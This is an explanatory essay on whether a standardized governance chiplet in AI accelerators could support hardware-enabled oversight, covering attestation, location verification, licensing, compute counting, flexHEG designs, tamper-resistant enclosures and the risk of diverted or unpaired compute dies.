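# Whether a Standardized Governance Chiplet Could Carry Hardware-Enabled AI Oversight

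## What a governance chiplet is and what oversight would ask of it

A governance chiplet is a proposed security component, a small, separate piece of silicon that would sit inside every advanced AI accelerator (a processor for AI training and inference, such as a data-center GPU). It would help outsiders check, or in some versions enforce, rules about where the accelerator is and what it computes. In the most ambitious version, a law or an international agreement would require the chiplet, its designers would publish the design for anyone to inspect, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and their competitors would all use the same one. Regulators and rival governments could then examine one small component instead of a different proprietary security system in each company's product.

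No known product contains a governance chiplet, and no known law requires one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, concerns the location of exported chips, not a common component. The closest design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) bases it on a "guarantee processor", an open-source, standardized processor that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and checks the chip's use against rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists a standalone chiplet as one option, alongside a processor built into another die and a plug-in device for existing servers. For outside developers who want to start soon, it recommends modifying the network card instead.

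The policy idea comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it, working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, current firmware and, where a rule required one, a current operating license, and would block the chip if either check failed. The report estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security.

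CNAS's December 2024 follow-up, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, used the now common name "hardware-enabled mechanism" for any function in AI hardware that helps verify or enforce a rule about the hardware's location or use. It also called for common security standards and suggested building on Caliptra, an open-source root-of-trust specification. Neither CNAS paper proposes a single shared die, which is a further step that needs its own argument.

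### Inside an accelerator package

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Advanced accelerators commonly combine several. One or more large compute dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them hold the model's weights and intermediate results. These sit on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that connects them. The manufacturer mounts the whole assembly, called the package, on a circuit board. A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies inside one package. The dies exchange data over die-to-die links, for which UCIe is the main open standard.

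Chip companies have already described chiplets that handle security. An AMD white paper on chiplet architecture describes an "anchor chiplet" that can run security controls for the whole package and manage traffic between its parts. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, which promotes products from the security company Rambus, assumes a "Main Security Chiplet" that determines which other dies can be trusted. *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, also in Semiconductor Engineering, names the Rambus designs on sale for that role. These parts protect a machine's owner from intruders, whereas a governance chiplet would have to enforce a rule against the owner, who has physical access to the machine and can take it apart.

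The usual alternative to a shared chiplet is a shared IP block, a reusable circuit design that a chipmaker builds into its own die. If ten companies adopt the same block, they produce ten different dies, and an inspector has to examine all ten to check that the block is intact. With a common chiplet, the inspector could take random samples of one part and compare physical scans with the published design, a check that Petrie and Aarne suggest for the guarantee processor. They expect a dedicated processor to be much easier to audit than a whole accelerator, because it can be smaller and simpler and its design can be published without revealing trade secrets. Much of that advantage also applies to an IP block, since a chipmaker can publish one block of an otherwise secret die, but only a separate chiplet can be physically the same across vendors.

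Anu Ramamurthy of the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-center hardware, told the 2026 Chiplet Summit that interoperability extends from the wiring up through firmware and software, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Standards Aim For Plug-n-Play*. A common governance die would therefore have to fit every vendor's package at all of those levels.

### How a device proves which firmware it runs

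Firmware is the low-level code that starts and manages a device. Under secure boot, a device runs only firmware that the manufacturer has digitally signed. Rollback protection also checks the version number, so an operator cannot reinstall an old release with a known security flaw. The root of trust is the small piece of hardware and fixed code that performs these checks, and all other security checks depend on it being correct.

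Attestation is how a device reports the result to an outside party, by signing a statement about its identity and the firmware it runs. For example, a regulator might want to confirm that an accelerator runs release 12 of its firmware, which fixed a faulty usage counter. The accelerator's security hardware holds a private key that never leaves the chip, and the regulator has the matching public key.

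1. The regulator sends the device a fresh random number.
2. The device computes a hash of the firmware it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the code changes.
3. It signs the hash and the random number together with its private key.
4. The regulator checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one just sent (which rules out a recording of an older answer), and compares the hash with the published hash for release 12.

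*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the signed measurement at the core of this exchange as the basis for most of what overseers would want. The regulator learns nothing about the owner's models or data.

However, this proof establishes only which code the device loaded, not whether that code has bugs or what the owner then did with the machine. If the owner can extract the private key, another device can produce the same signature. In a known attack on secure boot, an attacker swaps the firmware and disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. A device without defenses against this may accept the forged firmware.

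Much of the technology already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), drawing on work by the RAND Corporation, reports that Nvidia's H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and attestation. But Nvidia designed those features for cloud customers who share hardware, and they do not protect the GPU from someone with physical access and tools.

### A ladder of oversight tasks

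The least that oversight could require is proof of identity and firmware. More demanding tasks generally need access to more of the accelerator. Even the minimum is complicated for a separate chiplet, because it has to measure the firmware of the compute dies as well as its own.

The chiplet would also need to support location checks. A server at a known place sends the accelerator a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds puts the accelerator at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means 1,500 kilometers or less. Several servers can narrow the region. Signals in optical fiber are slower than light in a vacuum and internet routes are indirect, so any estimate tighter than this bound depends on assumptions about the network. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner with a private direct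 line could violate those assumptions and make the accelerator appear closer to a server than it is. Delaying the reply gains the owner little, because a regulator can treat an accelerator it cannot locate as if it were in a forbidden place. Ansari cites an estimate that running such a scheme in software, with several dozen servers, would cost under $1 million over several years. The security hardware needs a protected key and a fast path to the network, but no information about the workload.

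To enforce an operating license, the chiplet needs control over the compute dies. A license is a short signed message that permits a particular device to do a certain amount of work or run for a certain time. It identifies the device so that it cannot unlock another, and carries a serial number so that the owner cannot reuse it. When the allowance runs out, the accelerator slows or stops; one RAND scheme would cut it to 1% of its performance. Intel already uses the principle commercially, selling licenses that unlock features of its processors. The licensing mechanism does not imply a remote shutdown switch, as Fist and colleagues stress in a December 2024 CNAS paper, but an issuer can get the same result a little later by declining to renew a license. The dispute then becomes who issues licenses and how long they last.

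Counting computation matters because laws already use it as a threshold. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and regulators now rely on the developers' own figures. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and data transfers. Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined owner, since they are reachable through firmware and exist for debugging. (A license that expires after a fixed amount of work needs a trustworthy meter as well, so the steps overlap here.)

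Oversight would also need to combine counts from many chiplets, because the threshold applies to a whole training run rather than to one chip. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. A run of 10^25 operations spread over that many comes to about 6 × 10^20 on each, which an H100 in steady use passes within a few weeks whatever the workload. A high count on one accelerator is therefore little evidence that it took part in a run above the threshold. To total a run, the chiplets would have to exchange authenticated records of which accelerators worked together, without omitting any or counting the same work twice.

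The most demanding task is verifying claims about a training run, such as that the developer used or avoided certain data, carried out a required safety test, or did not use a prohibited training method. The security hardware needs access to the contents of memory, the instructions sent to the accelerator, or the traffic between accelerators. One proposal is an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. Another is for the developer to save snapshots of the model during training, so that inspectors can later rerun sampled segments and check whether the results match. Some questions cannot be answered even with full access. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching software for security holes, where the computation is the same whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them.

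Mechanisms for more demanding forms of oversight are further from ready. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms and classed attestation on existing commercial hardware and software-based location checks as near-term. Ansari classed hardware-enforced licensing, tamper-resistant metering and flexHEG-style claims about training as plausible but lacking working prototypes. As of April 2026, nobody had fabricated either of the two leading designs for on-chip metering. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature rather than an expert panel's judgment, but their order is hard to dispute.

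### Who would try to defeat it

How secure the chiplet has to be depends on its adversaries. A covert adversary breaks rules only if it expects not to be caught, while an overt one breaks them openly. The type of adversary determines what kind of secure enclosure, or physical barrier, the hardware needs. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has interfered, while a tamper-responsive one reacts to the interference, for example by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the accelerator.

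Domestic regulation deals with companies within reach of the law, which Petrie and Aarne treat as covert adversaries. A cheating firm would have to confine the secret to a few trusted employees and tamper with few enough machines that it could report them as lost. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests, as one of the larger known deceptions of this type. Random inspections and tamper-evident seals could do much to counter such cheating.

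Export control is harder. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Until the chips cross the border, the smuggler is a covert adversary. The final owner is in a country that inspectors will never visit and has little reason to hide anything, so a broken seal would not deter them. Only a mechanism that disables the accelerator, or that the owner cannot remove, would still be useful.

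A governance chiplet would face its most capable opponents under a treaty between states. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) imagines an agreement among chip-producing states that could require location verification and remote enforcement in every state-of-the-art AI chip. If such a treaty only verifies past conduct, a cheating state has to work covertly, though it might assign hundreds of specialists and might have helped design the part it wants to defeat. If the treaty also relies on the hardware to enforce future conduct, a state could openly renounce the treaty and assign thousands of experts to disable the mechanism.

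Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is a sufficient standard even against states, as in nuclear inspections, because opening and editing chips one at a time is impractical for thousands of them. This is persuasive for verification, but it does not cover a state that no longer cares about being detected. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that disables the accelerator.

### Four objections

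The oldest worry about a separate part is that someone will remove or replace it. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator's own die. At under 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. A chiplet would need another defense, such as pairing, which cryptographically binds a compute die to its own security chiplet so that the die won't work without it.

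A governance chiplet could also reduce performance. One that handles only keys and licenses would have little effect, but one that inspects everything entering and leaving an accelerator would have to handle an enormous flow of data, and Ansari found no published answer to how much that would slow the accelerator.

Standardization risks creating a single point of failure. If every accelerator carries the same chiplet, one design flaw or stolen signing key could affect all of them at once, including those of governments that adopted the chiplet for their own security.

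Finally, chipmakers and the countries that import accelerators may not want a governance chiplet. Chipmakers would have to include a component they do not control in their packages, and no outsider can integrate one without their help. Importing countries would be accepting hardware that a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, might use to restrict them.

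## What design studies say the chiplet could observe and enforce

The flexHEG reports give the fullest account of what a governance chiplet might do. David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, had the original idea, and an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), turned it into a first design. ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, published in April 2025. The first part gives an overview, the second covers the technical options, and the third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers treaties. The same few people wrote all four documents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

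In Dalrymple's first version, the hardware would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by itself, without bugs or any possibility of tampering, so no authority would need to know who owned an accelerator or where it was. By 2025 Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, thought this infeasible, at least for early versions. Hardware cannot observe a user's intentions, nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a device to check them, and nobody could justify trusting a device that much before it had been widely used. Inspectors would have to visit from time to time, which requires a register of owners and locations. The 2025 series therefore treats enforcement as optional, and the device may only produce evidence, which the owner hands over voluntarily or because a government demands it.

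### The four parts of flexHEG

The guarantee processor runs the checks. It needs a clock that the owner cannot change, a source of random numbers, hardware for cryptography, and enough general computing power to apply rules written later. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as powerful as one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (repeated computing units) in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, though they say less power might be enough. With that much power, it could redo a small sample of the accelerator's arithmetic and compare the answers.

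They suggest that, where parties distrust the manufacturer, the device should carry three processors from different companies and act on the majority's answer. In Aarne and Petrie's version for two rival blocs, each bloc makes its own processor to the same specification, and the device locks if the two disagree. Either arrangement would be less simple than a common part, because inspectors would again have several designs to examine. A single compromised processor might also be enough to sabotage the accelerator.

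The secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. In the tamper-responsive version, a fine conducting mesh runs through the walls, and sensors measure its electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through. When the sensors detect a change, the device erases its keys and may also disable the accelerator by triggering antifuses, tiny one-way switches spread through the compute die. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power.

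IBM and Private Machines sell cryptographic devices whose enclosures have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard. However, an accelerator gives off far more heat than those devices, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, and that heat has to escape through the enclosure's walls. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A governance chiplet could house the guarantee processor, and perhaps the interlock, but the protective enclosure would have to be engineered separately.

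The interlock can copy the accelerator's traffic for the guarantee processor to examine, and block whatever the rules forbid. Its main advantage is that it treats the accelerator as a black box, so Nvidia or Google would not have to reveal how their dies work, and the people adapting the interlock to a new accelerator would have less to learn.

The update process allows the rules to change but prevents the owner from removing them. The guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if enough members of a designated group have signed it. An owner could refuse to install an update, so each operating license would also specify a minimum firmware version, and the accelerator would stop if its firmware was older. Licenses can reach an isolated data center through a data diode, which is a one-way data connection.

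How often updates should happen is unsettled. Petrie and colleagues' interim report gives three months as an example. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) wanted rules that could change as often as every ten minutes so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. Short intervals would also make owners more dependent on whoever issues the updates. As a safeguard, a device could always return to a permanent minimum set of rules, such as a limit on the number of connected accelerators. But if someone found a security flaw in that minimum version, nobody could force owners to fix it.

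### Why the authors wanted a separate chip

The interim report's design puts the guarantee processor on its own chip for three reasons. A separate chip would be easier to audit, especially for outsiders who can see little of the accelerator's design or supply chain. Accelerator designers would have less to change, and different accelerators could use the same chip.

The proposed chip would sit next to the accelerator, in an enclosure around the whole circuit board. The reasons given for it apply unevenly to a chiplet inside the package. A chiplet would be just as easy to audit and nearly as easy to reuse, but it would save less design work because the accelerator's manufacturer would have to make room for it, connect it and test the finished package.

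If the governance chiplet's design were public, inspectors could compare scans of the chiplet with it. Companies that assemble multi-die packages usually cannot see the design files of the chiplets they buy, according to *ToSHI*, a survey of security risks in these packages by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues. A dishonest foundry could add hidden circuits during manufacture, and the survey found no universal standard or independent body for validating chiplets. Governments would still have to set up a body to inspect the governance chiplet. Scans of the chiplet also would not cover the compute die next to it, so inspectors would have to trust that die as well if the chiplet relies on figures from it.

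Aarne and Petrie argue that a common component would be easier for governments to require. Chipmakers often build their security features so tightly into their own CPUs and GPUs that a government could not easily make a competitor copy them. Commercial designers are also in a hurry, and their customers are poorly placed to judge security. Aarne and Petrie prefer components from nonprofit open-source projects, such as Caliptra and OpenTitan, another open root of trust.

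However, later flexHEG proposals do not require a separate chip. In February 2025 Dalrymple said that the secure processor "doesn't need to be on a separate die". The original design used a separate die because the team planned to demonstrate it with an existing Nvidia processor. A future accelerator could include the secure processor as an isolated section of the main die. Two months later Petrie and Aarne wrote that building the hardware into the main die or the accelerator's circuit board would give the best security and access to data, since signals that never leave a die are much harder for attackers to alter. They proposed putting the checking logic in a dedicated block with a published design so that it could still be audited. The interim report had already acknowledged a major drawback of a separate chip, which is that someone might obtain accelerators without it unless the two were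 cryptographically paired.

The people who know the proposal best regard a separate die as one reasonable choice among several. Their case for it is strongest where buyers distrust the accelerator's maker or where many vendors must meet the same rule.

### On the management bus or on the data path

What a chiplet can observe depends mostly on where it connects. Servers have a management bus, a set of slow connections that controllers use to start components, load firmware, and read temperatures and power use. A chiplet attached only to this bus could identify the accelerator, check its firmware, and record its power use. Because the bus carries little traffic, the same chiplet could serve several generations of accelerators. But it would depend on the accelerator's own reports for most facts about the workload.

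Power readings are a partial exception. An owner would struggle to falsify them without altering the hardware, and different kinds of computation produce different patterns of power use. The readings might show that a supposedly idle accelerator was busy, but they would not identify the model it was training.

The chiplet might also read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, as Nvidia lets other devices do. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner could fake the data, because it passes through several components on its way to the chiplet. When they wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which hides a customer's work from the machine's operator, blocked all such reads.

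A chiplet on the data path acts as an interlock. It can observe and stop traffic directly, so it does not have to rely on the accelerator's reports of what went in or out. However, it has to process data as fast as the data moves. On an H100, an interlock between the compute die and the memory would have to handle about 3 terabytes a second. One that guarded only the package's outside connections would have to handle 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (Nvidia's connection between GPUs) and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe.

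To make this manageable, Petrie and Aarne would give the guarantee processor access to a simple buffer on the path and leave most of the networking to existing hardware. Even then, faster accelerators might need faster interlocks. This weakens the argument from reuse, because manufacturers would most often have to redesign the version of the chiplet that can observe the most.

An interlock can observe inputs and outputs, but not the arithmetic between them. Any one accelerator in a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Only the flow of data between accelerators shows that they are all working on the same model.

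The table below lists the access that each task on the ladder of oversight needs. The last column covers a block about the size of Caliptra, which protects keys, measures firmware and signs attestations.

| Task | Access it needs | Could a Caliptra-sized block do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove identity and firmware | A protected key and measurements of firmware on the other dies | Yes |
| Check location | A protected key and a fast route to the network | Yes, given the route |
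| Enforce an operating license | A trusted clock or meter, and control over the compute dies | In part: it could check the license, but the compute dies would have to obey it |
| Count one accelerator's operations | Counters, instructions or power readings | Only by passing on figures from elsewhere |
| Total a run across many accelerators | The data path and authenticated links between devices | No |
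| Verify training data, methods or tests | The data path, memory and enough computing power to recheck samples | No |

The flexHEG paper did not test Caliptra in these roles, so the last column is an inference from Caliptra's functions. The paper suggests extending Caliptra or OpenTitan to make a guarantee processor, which implies that neither is sufficient as is.

Petrie and colleagues say flexHEG would improve location checks mainly by giving the key better physical protection. They also describe a more private version in which the accelerator sends the challenge to a known server and times the answer. The accelerator could then certify that it was in a permitted country without identifying itself to the server.

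Checking a license's signature takes very little hardware, but enforcing the license is harder. The owner controls every message that reaches the device and would block any command to stop, so the accelerator has to stop by default when the license expires. That requires a circuit in the compute dies, or in their power supply, that the owner cannot override. The license can be measured in cycles instead of clock time, but an owner could then leave the accelerator idle and save the allowance for later.

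### Counting the operations in a training run

The best-developed proposal for a data-path chiplet is to count the operations that went into a model. Petrie and Aarne would have each interlock keep a log that travels with the data. The log would have a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced that data, to avoid double counting as data moves back and forth.

Before the run starts, the operator turns every accelerator off long enough to clear its memory, so that no earlier results carry over. Each interlock then gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero. With two accelerators, A and B, the exchange could go like this:

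1. A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. The attached log reads A = 2,000.
2. B copies the log, performs 1,000 operations of its own and returns the new result. The log now reads A = 2,000 and B = 1,000.
3. A compares the incoming log with its own, entry by entry, and keeps the higher number each time. It still has A = 2,000 and now adds B = 1,000, for a total of 3,000.
4. A performs another 500 operations. Its log reads A = 2,500 and B = 1,000, for a total of 3,500.

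With a single running total, A would have added the 3,000 that arrived in step 3 to the 2,000 it already had, and reported 5,000. In general, if *N*(*s*) is the logged count for accelerator *s*, then on receiving data an interlock sets

*N*(*s*) = max(*N*(*s*) in its own log, *N*(*s*) in the incoming log)

for every *s*, and the total behind the data is the sum of all the *N*(*s*). Taking the maximum works because each count can only rise, so the highest figure for an accelerator already includes all the lower ones.

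When the finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that links the log to a hash of the model's weights. A regulator can check the signature without seeing the weights. The developer need not reveal the exact number of operations, because the guarantee processor could certify only that a model with this hash took fewer than, say, 10^25. The processors could also use the log to enforce a limit. Petrie and colleagues' interim report proposes that they refuse to combine intermediate results if the combined total would exceed it.

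Each log entry takes about 30 bytes, so a cluster of a million accelerators would need logs of about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators usually send one another. Log size would matter more in a workload that exchanged many short messages, each with a full log attached. For such workloads, they suggest that intermediate devices could summarize groups of entries.

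If an accelerator streams data after sending its log, work done in between could affect the data without appearing in the log. The interlock would therefore add an allowance for that work in advance and cut off the stream if the accelerator exceeded it. The error does not build up from one device to the next, because the receiver takes maximums rather than adding the allowances.

A developer that wanted to cheat would probably try to bring in the results of earlier computation disguised as something else. For example, it could train a model up to the limit, save the weights and feed them into a "new" run as training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock log a hash of all outside data and that an auditor confirm where the data came from. Alternatively, the interlock could accept only data whose hash had been public for some months. If the limit were 10^26 operations and the delay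 three months, a developer trying to reach 10^27 would need about ten successive runs, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take at least 30 months. The interlock could still accept small amounts of unexplained data, up to a cumulative limit.

The scheme's weaker point is the count on each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can keep this count accurately from performance counters, the instructions sent to the accelerator or its power use. If the accelerator's counters report half of the true figure, every log in the cluster will contain the same error. One fallback is to estimate the count from running time. The interim report lists the secure processor's clock cycles among the few things that can be trusted without trusting the GPU, so the processor could calculate the count as if the accelerator ran at full speed whenever it was on. This would give a reliable upper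 limit, but it would overstate the computing done by honest developers, whose accelerators spend part of each run waiting for data.

Better meters would still not detect a developer who trained several smaller models separately and then combined them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Since the parts never exchange data during training, no log would connect them. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single model with the same total computation, and suggest lowering thresholds to compensate or asking developers to report what each model is for. Lowering thresholds relies on a guess about future AI design, and reporting brings back ordinary paperwork.

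Claims about how a developer trained a model are harder to handle, because one number per accelerator no longer summarizes what matters. Petrie and Aarne would prefer the developer's software to declare each operation as it happens, while the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample to check the declarations. They estimate that each accelerator would generate 10 kilobytes of declarations a second. That comes to 1 gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators and 10 gigabytes a second for a million, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write. No single chiplet could hold the whole record, so the devices would have to analyze it jointly, a much more demanding job than checking signatures on a small security die. Petrie and Aarne say this needs significant research.

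### Other components that could do the job

Accelerators and servers already contain processors that could take on some of this work. Those on the main die have the best access. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small control processors on each GPU, and one group of them, the GPU System Processor, can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. An attacker would also have trouble reaching signals inside the die. But these processors' design is secret and only Nvidia can sign their firmware, so a rival government would have to take Nvidia's word for what they do.

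High-bandwidth memory is a less obvious alternative to the chiplet, but in some ways a closer one. All leading accelerators use it, and it varies less between them than most other parts do. A processor in the memory stack could take snapshots directly and recheck samples of the accelerator's work. The processor would also be hard to leave out, because an accelerator is of little use without its memory. However, when Petrie and Aarne wrote, memory stacks had little or no programmable computing ability, though Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add some.

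Network cards are more practical in the short term. A modern card such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles up to 100 gigabytes a second, encrypts data as it passes through and has its own programmable processors. Data centers can also replace the cards, as Amazon does with its own. Amazon's Nitro system already uses the network card as a security boundary between customers. For these reasons, Petrie and Aarne recommend that outside developers start with network cards.

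But a network card can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over NLink without using the network cards. A modified card could monitor traffic between racks, and might try to read the GPUs' memory, but it could not independently monitor the computation inside a rack. A chiplet in each package could do so if it sat on the NVLink connections.

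The server's control module, a plug-in board that manages the machine, is the easiest part to change. An industry standard, DC-SCM, defines its connections. Operators can swap it without replacing the motherboard, and performance depends little on it. It already receives power readings. Because it is off the main data path, though, an owner could more easily feed it false information. It can observe roughly what a governance chiplet on the management bus could, so a regulator would have to explain why identity, firmware and power checks justify putting a new die in every package. The best justification is physical security, because a key inside the accelerator's package is harder to separate from the accelerator.

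Some checks might need no new component. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software that uses the security features of existing CPUs and GPUs to sign a record of the code and data in a training run. The record can show what happened in that run, but it cannot stop a developer from using other software that doesn't make one. Petrie and Aarne think this approach could be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a serious effort to defeat it.

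### Academic designs and prototypes

Computer engineers have studied security hardware for multi-die packages for reasons unrelated to AI. The most relevant designs use the interposer under the dies as the root of trust. An ordinary interposer only carries signals, but an active interposer also contains circuits. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) proposed buying untrusted chiplets on the open market and mounting them on a trusted active interposer that controls how they communicate.

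A fuller version, *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020), describes a system with 64 processor cores and shared memory. The interposer continuously checks the chiplets' activity against security policies, using circuits physically separate from the chiplets. The designers tested the design in hardware simulation against several kinds of attack and worked out the physical layout with commercial-grade design tools. Research on the idea has continued with *2.5D Root of Trust: Securing the Chiplet Ecosystem* (2026), which cites the 2020 design.

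This is good evidence that a package can contain an interlock that does not depend on the dies around it being trustworthy. It is weaker evidence for AI accelerators. The cores were Arm's Cortex-M0, a very small processor for simple devices, and they communicated over a basic bus with far less traffic than an H100. The system's manufacturer also makes the interposer in this scheme, whereas a regulator would want protection from the manufacturer as well as the owner. An interposer would be better placed than a governance chiplet to observe traffic, but less suitable as a common part, because it has to match the dies on top of it and Nvidia and AMD could not easily share one.

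There are also designs for a dedicated security die. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) cites one, a root-of-trust hardware security module for packages with several dies. Such designs would have to supply much of their own security policy. Vashistha and colleagues found that UCIe 1.0, the first version of the die-to-die standard, relied on protections from older connection standards and did not specify how to secure the package as a whole.

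FlexHEG prototypes have been modest. The interim report describes a demonstration, in development in 2024, that used off-the-shelf parts and open-source hardware and software and would cost under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. It was not intended to meet all of the report's security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype could measure an accelerator's power use at high resolution, which corresponds to the less demanding, management-bus end of the range. Separately, developers had used existing confidential computing hardware to run an evaluation in which the tester could not see the model and the model's owner could not see the test.

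These demonstrations do not test the hardest claims in the reports. Most of the flexHEG design exists only on paper, as an argument that each part resembles something engineers have already built. Working through a design on paper can show which data a rule needs and reveal mistakes such as double counting, but it cannot establish how often a tamper sensor would destroy an accelerator nobody had tampered with, whether an interlock would keep up during a real training run, or how long a well-funded team would need to defeat it. The reports express confidence that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules.

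The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published a proposal by one of the flexHEG authors for a three-year program costing about $30 million. The program would aim to build a prototype that works in a relevant environment, at level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Industry would then have to develop it into a product. According to the proposal, companies are unlikely to build the prototype on their own because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives.

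## Whether a separate die is easier to remove or replace than on-die logic

A foundry uses a set of masks to print a die's circuits onto a wafer. Every die made from the same masks has the same circuits, so if the security logic is part of the compute die, anyone who obtains a working compute die also gets the security logic. A governance chiplet is made from its own masks, perhaps in another factory, so people can ship, sell or steal the compute die without the chiplet until someone mounts both dies in one package.

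Someone trying to evade oversight could divert compute dies before assembly and have another company package them. A dishonest assembler could fit an imitation chiplet that approves everything. An owner could also try to disconnect the chiplet in a finished accelerator, though this is delicate work because thousands of tiny joints hold each die to the interposer.

Petrie and Aarne concede that diverting components before the guarantee processor is added would be harder if the processor were on the accelerator's own mask. They also expect retrofitted hardware to be easier for attackers to separate from the accelerator than integrated hardware. A chiplet falls somewhere between the two because it shares the accelerator's package but not its mask.

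Large numbers of compute dies have already reached prohibited buyers. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Huawei used shell companies to order dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million logic dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and that Huawei now has all of them. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total above 2.9 million and calls the stock a "die bank". The research institute Epoch AI notes reports that many of the logic dies in the later Ascend 910C came from TSMC.

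Each 910C combines two of these dies with high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had stockpiled separately. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, so 2 million dies would yield roughly 750,000 working accelerators. A buyer with access to packaging can evidently turn stockpiled dies into accelerators later, though some dies will be lost in the process.

However, Huawei designed the Ascend itself. A company that secretly orders its own design would leave out any governance logic, whether on the compute die or on a separate one. Neither pairing nor shared masks would have helped, because TSMC misidentified its customer.

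US rules now address that mistake. In January 2025 the government limited advanced chip production to a list of approved designers and presumed that chips from anyone else fall under export controls. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows the ways in which foundries and outside packaging companies can overcome that presumption. Packaging is thus already a checkpoint under US law, and a chiplet requirement could use it by making packaging companies account for every compute die they receive and every chiplet they fit. This would catch much ordinary diversion, but only at companies that obey the law.

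### How pairing would work

To counter diversion, the flexHEG team suggests pairing each compute die with its own chiplet, so that the die would not work without it. Petrie and colleagues mention the idea only in a footnote in their interim report and leave the method as an open research question.

In principle, pairing can reuse the attestation exchange, with the compute die in the regulator's place. During assembly the chiplet generates a private key that never leaves it, and the assembler writes the matching public key into memory on the compute die that nobody can rewrite. The following steps then take place each time the accelerator starts:

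1. The compute die sends the chiplet a fresh random number.
2. The chiplet signs the number with its private key.
3. The compute die checks the signature against the stored public key, and turns on its arithmetic units only if the two match.

The chiplet should identify the compute die in the same way. Otherwise someone could use a genuine chiplet to vouch for a different processor.

Pairing the compute die with a governance chiplet can prevent diversion only if the compute die stays locked until it is paired. Otherwise, a thief could take the die before pairing and run it freely. But manufacturers test dies before packaging them, so there must be some way to run an unpaired die, and whoever controls that test mode can defeat the lock.

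A dishonest assembler could also pair the compute die with an imitation chiplet if the die accepts whatever public key the assembler writes to it. A stronger design would build a regulator's public key into the die's circuits, so that the die accepts only chiplets with a certificate signed by the regulator. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* similarly proposes fixing its licensing keys in the circuit, to reduce the risk that someone misconfigures them after manufacture.

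If accelerators needed a certified chiplet to work, the supply of chiplets would limit the number of working accelerators. A regulator could then focus on counting one part from a known source instead of tracking every vendor's compute dies around the world. The chiplet factory would need close supervision, because any extra chiplets it made could activate diverted dies.

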